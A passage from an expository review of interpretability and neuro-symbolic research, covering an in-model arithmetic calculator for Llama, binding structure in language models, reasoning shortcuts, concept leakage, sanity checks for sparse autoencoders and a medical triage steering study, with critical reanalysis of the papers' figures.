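All the problems use two whole numbers from 0 to 999. Besides modulo and multiplication, the training problems cover the greatest common divisor, the least common multiple, square modulo (the remainder after dividing the square of one number by the other), and three bitwise operations, which combine the two numbers' binary digits position by position. For multiplication and the least common multiple, the answer is only the last three digits of the result, so that it is a single token. For example, 932 × 152 is 141,664, so the answer is 664 (the paper mistakenly gives 816). Addition and integer division appeared only in the test.

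The researchers compared the calculator with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells Llama to explain its reasoning step by step, and with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the thesis:

| Problem type | Llama alone | Chain of thought | LoRA | With calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
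| Modulo | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Square modulo | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
| Addition (held out) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
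| Integer division (held out) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, reported 82.86% lower loss than the two alternatives and 24.5 times as many problems solved. The published version, from November 2025, reports 88.6% lower loss and 15.4 times as many problems solved.

Even the lower multiple is misleading. It comes from dividing the calculator's accuracy by the alternative's for each of the eight trained problem types, averaging those ratios for each alternative (16.9 for chain-of-thought prompting and 13.8 for LoRA), and then averaging the two results. A single type on which an alternative almost always fails can dominate this average. Chain-of-thought prompting got 1.1% on bitwise XOR, which gives a ratio of 90, and without that type its average ratio would be about 6.5. If we average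 the accuracies first, the calculator gets 90% on the trained types, chain of thought 31% and LoRA 21%. The calculator is then about three times as accurate as chain of thought and four times as accurate as LoRA, which is still a large improvement.

We should also expect this improvement, since neither alternative had a calculator. LoRA had to learn multiplication from examples, while the researchers had programmed the correct procedure into their own system. With chain of thought, a small model from 2024 had to carry out every step itself, and it made elementary mistakes. In one example, Llama split 601 into 6 hundreds, 1 ten and 1 one, and so got 717 for 601 + 106. As with ActivationReasoning, it would be more informative to compare against a system that writes the problem out as text, in this case as input to the same Python functions.

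The bypass worked well but missed some addition problems, so accuracy on addition fell below 100%. LoRA reduced it much more, because its added weights affect every question.

### Later versions

The calculator also works in a smaller model. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 24.3% on the ten problem types without the calculator and 80.5% with it. Its score on bitwise AND rose from 0% to 90%.

The linear encoder performed poorly with varied wording and little training data. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) replaces it with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every token in the question. With 1,000 examples and several phrasings of each problem type, average accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 53.6% for the linear encoder. The new encoder was also more robust in tests with four- and six-digit numbers.

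The thesis's earlier account of the three-digit experiment suggests that misread numbers had been a major cause of errors. The linear encoder got an average of 0.59 digits wrong in each three-digit number, and the transformer got 0.03 wrong. Accuracy on square modulo rose from 8.3% to 100%, although both systems used the same rules and decoder design. The test sets seem to have been small, however. For instance, Llama's 52.8% on integer division matches 19 correct answers out of 36.

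The better encoder is less informative about Llama. It worked best at layer 2, where Llama has done little processing and each number is still close to its original token. It also has four layers of its own, so the encoder itself can determine which number comes first and which operation the question requires. A linear encoder at layer 17 depends much more on Llama having gathered this information at the last token.

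Dhanraj also tried storing more complicated structures. In the game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. The system encoded failed guesses such as 3 × 6 + 6 − 11 as nested bindings, summed them into one vector, and used a decoder to write this memory into Llama's hidden state. After training on about 200 puzzles, the system scored better than Llama without the memory, but Dhanraj describes these results as preliminary.

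All these systems need someone to define the vector format in advance, and the arithmetic system also needs a rule for each type of problem. Dhanraj suggests learning both from data in future.

### What the calculation explains

The inserted calculation is easy to inspect. For the question about 842 and 910, we can see which digits the system read, which rule it chose and what result it obtained. If it misread 842 as 847, the mistake is visible before Llama produces any output, and a program could correct it.

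This explains the calculator, but not how Llama does arithmetic. Like the logic engine in ActivationReasoning, the Python code does a computation that the model would otherwise have to do itself. The multiplication rule cannot describe Llama's own method, because Llama alone is right only 1.1% of the time.

The calculator also doesn't fully determine the output. Half of the original hidden state remains, and the states at earlier tokens are unchanged, so Llama's own calculation can continue alongside the inserted one. For multiplication, the calculator raises accuracy from 1.1% to 95.6%, so most of the correct answers almost certainly come from it. For the greatest common divisor, Llama alone is right 62.6% of the time, so a correct answer could come from either source. We could test this by replacing the calculator's result with a different number and checking whether the output changes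 to match.

### Whether language models already use bindings

Llama may not need an encoder to have something like bindings. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for them in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They describe a hidden state as a collection of fillers, such as "doctor", each in a role, such as "subject":

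h ≈ W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, so the sum in brackets is a tensor product representation. The researchers choose the fillers and roles, and learn the vectors, along with W and b, from the model's hidden states. They then replace the hidden states with the formula's output and check whether the model still gives the right answers.

Their most thorough test was on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the hidden states for the whole problem at every layer, except those for wording that was the same each time. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. This result required a version of the formula in which each hidden state contains the current symbol and all earlier ones, with roles designed for the task. A version that recorded which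 symbols had appeared but not their positions did worse.

McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of the structure. For −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. Subtracting the formula's term for 3 in its role and adding the term for 8 in the same role should change the answer to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time, as did edits that swapped the positions of two numbers. The average over 31 kinds of edit, across all six tasks, was 90.3%. This is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses the structure, especially since the researchers had fitted the formula only to reproduce hidden states, whereas distributed alignment search is trained directly on the kind of swaps used to test it.

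Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of formula to imitate activation patching. Their prompts included "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Ordinary patching would copy a hidden state from a run on the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". They instead used the formula to calculate the difference between having "actor" and "linguist" as the subject, and added it to the hidden state. In three language models, the effects across layers and token positions were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999.

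McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula captures systematic binding or just memorises a separate vector for every pair, such as "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object", which would also let it fit the hidden states. They withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula to the hidden states at the full stops after lists and sentences. They then used a separate network to reconstruct the original text from the formula's output. Without systematic binding, the best possible strategy would be to guess how the unfamiliar items fit into the remaining positions, which for three items succeeds one time in six. The formula did substantially better than that.

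These results suggest that language models combine items and positions systematically, but they don't show that the method is circular convolution. Circular convolution is only one of many kinds of binding the formula allows, since it sums the entries of a tensor product in groups, which the matrix W could also do. A good fit also doesn't show that the model represents every distinction in the formula. If a model recorded only positions counted from the left, a formula that used positions counted from both ends could still fit it perfectly.

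McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the structure of the representations, not how the network produces them. In the arithmetic task, the formula adds separate terms for the symbols and has no term for an intermediate result such as 3 × −4. GPT-OSS therefore still has to do the multiplication at later tokens, where the researchers left its computation unchanged.

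## When a concept's label does not match what the model encodes

The calculator inside Llama works only if the vector it reads as 842 really stands for 842. Concept layers, logic rules and labelled features depend on their names in the same way. A name can be wrong, as when a unit called "red light" responds to pedestrians. It can be incomplete, as when a unit called "sports" also carries information about gender. Or it can be right, while changing the unit still fails to change the output as the name suggests. (With parasite features it is the other way round: swapping them changes the output, but the model does not use them as the proposed variable.)

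### Right answers from the wrong concepts

In many neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network recognises concepts in the input, such as objects in a picture, and fixed rules then turn those concepts into an answer. Labelling every concept in every input is expensive, so designers usually train the network only on the final answers. The network can then learn the wrong meaning for a concept while the system still gives the right answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026).

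One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network reports "red light" whenever it sees either one, and never reports "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, so nothing in training penalises the mistake. But if we put the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road, the confusion becomes dangerous:

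| On the road | Network reports | Car's decision | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | go |
| Both | red light | stop | stop | go |

The car's explanations were already wrong before the rules changed, since its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light that wasn't there. A formal check that the car stops whenever its network outputs "pedestrian" would pass, because the network never outputs that label. However, Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people only need accurate answers under the same rules.

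### When shortcuts exist

A shortcut is possible when the rules give the same answer for several combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to encode one combination as another. More data may not help, because even when the training set covers every possible scene, a network that mixes up these combinations gives the same answers as one that encodes them correctly.

The number of shortcuts grows very quickly. If M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. To get the number of shortcuts, we multiply these numbers for all the answers and subtract 1 for the correct mapping. In the table, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. If we add a third concept, "green light", and let the car go only when it sees a green light and neither of the others, seven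 of the eight combinations mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ × 1¹ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

Restricting the network can eliminate most of these shortcuts. Suppose a system looks at two handwritten bits and says whether they differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it must read each bit separately, with the same recogniser, only one remains, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the system must add the bits instead of comparing them, that shortcut disappears too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

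Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how hard it is to show that a set of rules allows no shortcut. They considered one-to-one mappings, in which every output of the network stands for a different concept. For example, suppose four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight mappings satisfy these rules. Labeling the first output as 0 means the last must be 3, which leaves two mappings. Labeling either of the middle outputs as well leaves only one.

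They proved that deciding whether the intended mapping is the only valid one is coNP-complete. A single alternative mapping is enough to show that a shortcut exists, and it is easy to check once found. Showing that there is no shortcut requires ruling out every alternative, which in general is as hard as proving that no assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case, but the researchers provide a solver that can do it for many small rule sets.

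Swapping two concepts at a time and checking whether the rules still hold is simpler, but it can miss relabelings that change more than two concepts. If the rules require each of three outputs to be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2, every swap breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy the rules as well as 0, 1, 2 does.

### Anchoring concepts with a few labelled examples

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made do with very few labels by using prototypes. Their network turns each image into a vector z, and the prototype m_c of a concept c is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of the concept depends on the distance to each prototype:

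p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

The sum covers all the competing concepts. If 4 and 9 are the only candidates and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the image has an 88% probability of being a 4. Training rewards the network for satisfying the rules, but each correction also depends on how close the image is to each prototype. An image that looks like the labelled 4 is therefore harder to reinterpret as a 6 just to get an addition right.

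They tested the method on three tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the system sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum, with many digit combinations missing. In Kand-Logic, it decides whether coloured shapes form a pattern. BDD-OIA uses real driving scenes. The scores below are concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. Concept F1 falls when the network misses a concept or reports one that is absent.

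| Training | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and answers only | 4% | 25% | 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining on labelled concepts | 55% | 91% | 5% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 94% | 16% |

For the first two tasks, the researchers labelled only one image per concept. The ordinary pretraining also used over 150 altered copies of these images. On Kand-Logic, this pretraining did nearly as well as the prototypes, so most of the improvement there came from having any labels at all. The prototypes helped substantially on the digits.

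On the driving scenes, the score was only 16% even after the researchers labelled 126 images, with a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. So the remedy has not solved the problem for driving, where confusing a pedestrian with a red light would matter most. It also depends on having a label for every concept. When the researchers left one concept in Kand-Logic unlabelled, the score fell from 94% to 65%, and with two unlabelled it fell to 42%.

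### Changing how the rules guide training

Differentiable logic programming tries to get more out of the rules themselves. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules as a matrix with one row per rule and a column for every statement and its negation. The network gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and the extent to which a rule's conditions hold is

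1 − min(1, Σ(1 − w))

where w is the truth value of each condition. Two conditions with values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1 − (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.7. A requirement such as "if the sum is 5, the digits are 2 and 3" becomes a rule that derives an error when the sum is 5 and the network has read anything else. Training pushes the error towards 0, and gradient descent traces it back to the particular reading that caused it.

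In one test, the network had labels for every digit except 6. It also had a rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the image is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never calling an upside-down image a 9. With a competing method, Semantic Loss, the network called none of the rotated images a 9 and recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92.3% of them, while four of the six neuro-symbolic methods it was compared with recognised none. But DeepStochLog, an older system, recognised 97.7%. When the missing digit was 9, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% and Takemura and Inoue's method 65.6%.

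Another test, MNIST-Half, uses only the digits 0 to 4 and starts with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1, but a network can also satisfy them by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The researchers then added sums that rule out such readings and measured how many digits each system recognised:

| Sums in training | Takemura and Inoue | NeurASP | Semantic Loss | DeepProbLog |
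|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Adding 0 + 2 = 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Adding 0 + 3 = 3 as well | 80.1% | 91.7% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| Adding 0 + 4 = 4 as well | 99.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the test images are 0s and 1s, so the two better systems had probably learned only the digits that the original sums determine. Once 0 + 2 = 2 is included, only the correct reading fits every sum, so the low scores after that must come from how the systems train. DeepProbLog scored far below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that something in its training went badly wrong. Eliminating shortcuts from the rules is therefore not enough if training fails to find the correct reading. All of these tests used images of single digits.

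### Units that carry more than their label

A unit can also roughly match its concept label while encoding other information, which researchers call concept leakage. This can happen because a unit's activation is usually a number on a continuous scale, so it can encode more than whether the concept is present. If the listed concepts leave out something that helps with the prediction, training pushes the network to encode it in those numbers.

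Suppose a model that scores job applicants has a unit labelled "sports" and adds 5 times its activation to the score. Among applicants who play a sport, the activation is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, and for everyone else it is 0. The unit identifies who plays a sport perfectly, since any threshold between 0 and 0.6 gives the right answer. It adds 4 points to the scores of men who play and 3 to those of women who play. If we set the activation to 0, their scores drop by those amounts, so our measurement of the unit's effect is correct. But the explanation "this applicant scored higher for playing a sport" leaves out that one of the men's points depends on gender.

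To detect the leak, we can take only applicants who play a sport and try to predict their gender from the unit. We need to hold sport constant because, if more men than women play sports, even a unit that encodes only sport would help to predict gender across all applicants. We can also replace each activation with the correct value, 1 or 0, and check whether the gap between men and women disappears. Steerling's designers trained it partly with correct concept values for a similar reason. AlignSAE's penalty on correlations discourages other features from duplicating a labelled slot, but it does not check what else the slot contains.

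### Whether sparse autoencoder features belong to the network

We need to know whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is a real unit of the network before we ask whether it has the right name. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and sparsity.

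When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They found almost only the most common features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE was random. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The headline comparison was:

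| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Random" is a little misleading for the version whose directions could move. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training had considerable freedom. All the versions also learned some of their weights. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual tests can't certify that trained SAEs learn meaningful features. The results do not show that trained SAEs learn nothing. A researcher who reports a high score should at least report a partly random SAE's score on the same test.

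Korznikov and colleagues also cite findings, including those of Paulo and Belrose in 2025, that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on the random seed that sets its starting weights, even when the network and training text are the same. Several of the resulting dictionaries might be useful, but there is only weak reason to consider a feature that appears with just one seed a basic unit of the network.

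### Clear descriptions and unpredictable effects

Even a feature with an accurate description may not be a reliable way to control the model. The texts that activate it show what it detects, but not how it affects the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one feature at a time from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, across many texts, and recorded the change in every next-token logit. Their baseline was a run on the SAE's full reconstruction, so that the SAE's errors would not count as effects of the feature.

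In all three kinds of SAE they tested, the researchers found few features whose removal changed the logits in the same direction every time. To explain this, they distinguish value-like features, which represent fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support operations whose results depend on the text, such as copying.

In one copying task, the prompt contains the words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five, so the next word should be "enlarged". A feature that supports the copying helps to produce "enlarged" here and a different word in the next prompt, so no single change to the logits would capture its effect, even though its description could be accurate. Pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects. The effects of value-like features more often followed a pattern, but usually one with several directions.

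Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the features. They selected the value-like ones by searching for features that could change a fact in the output, and the pointer-like ones by how regularly they were active during a task. A copying feature with scattered effects may still be useful for control, since removing it might reliably stop the model from copying. But steering with it to promote one particular word will give inconsistent results.

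### The triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether information inside a model can be used to correct its mistakes. The task was medical triage, deciding which patients need urgent attention. Basu and colleagues used 400 cases, 144 of them hazardous. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real patient messages. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65.

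A probe on Qwen's hidden states did much better. Its AUROC was 0.982, which means that if we pick one hazardous and one harmless case at random, the probe gives the hazardous one the higher score 98.2% of the time. The researchers then tried four kinds of intervention. They edited Steerling's concepts, and in Qwen they changed SAE features and added two steering directions, each based on the difference between detected and missed hazards. These were the main results:

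| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

(The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by the doctor.)

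Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it, with a gap of 53 percentage points. They calculated that gap by subtracting the share of hazards detected from the AUROC, but the two measure different things. Their keyword search also missed many answers in which Qwen did recommend urgent action. With a better search, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

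The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Two thirds of the doctor's cases were hazardous, compared with 6% of the real messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart, perhaps by their style, would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did considerably better, so Qwen's hidden states probably do contain information about the hazards. Testing the probe on each source separately would be a fairer measure.

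The Steerling result is weak evidence about concept editing in general, because Steerling could hardly do the task even before editing. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. If an edit made it answer again at random, with the same 36% chance of detecting each of the doctor's hazards, we would expect it to correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. Setting random concepts to 0 had a similar effect, correcting 31% of the misses and losing 62% of the detections. The concepts were also barely active, with 99.92% of activations below 0.01. This may be partly because many of Steerling's less common concepts did not respond to steering before mid-training.

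The SAE result is also weak evidence. The researchers trained their SAE on only 62,662 tokens, compared with 500 million in the study by Korznikov and colleagues. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. No answer changed in any condition, even when the researchers doubled the strength of the edits. They suggest that later layers compensated for the changes, but the edits may have been too weak.

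Steering at layer 23 gives the best evidence of a real but limited effect. At half strength, it helped the model catch a net ten more hazards, while steering in a random direction made it catch a net six fewer. Even at full strength, the model still missed three quarters of the hazards it had missed before. The researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they were trying to correct, so it might do worse on new ones. The comparison also leaves out false alarms on harmless cases.

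Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. The monitor would need only the information in the hidden states, not a way to make the model act on it.
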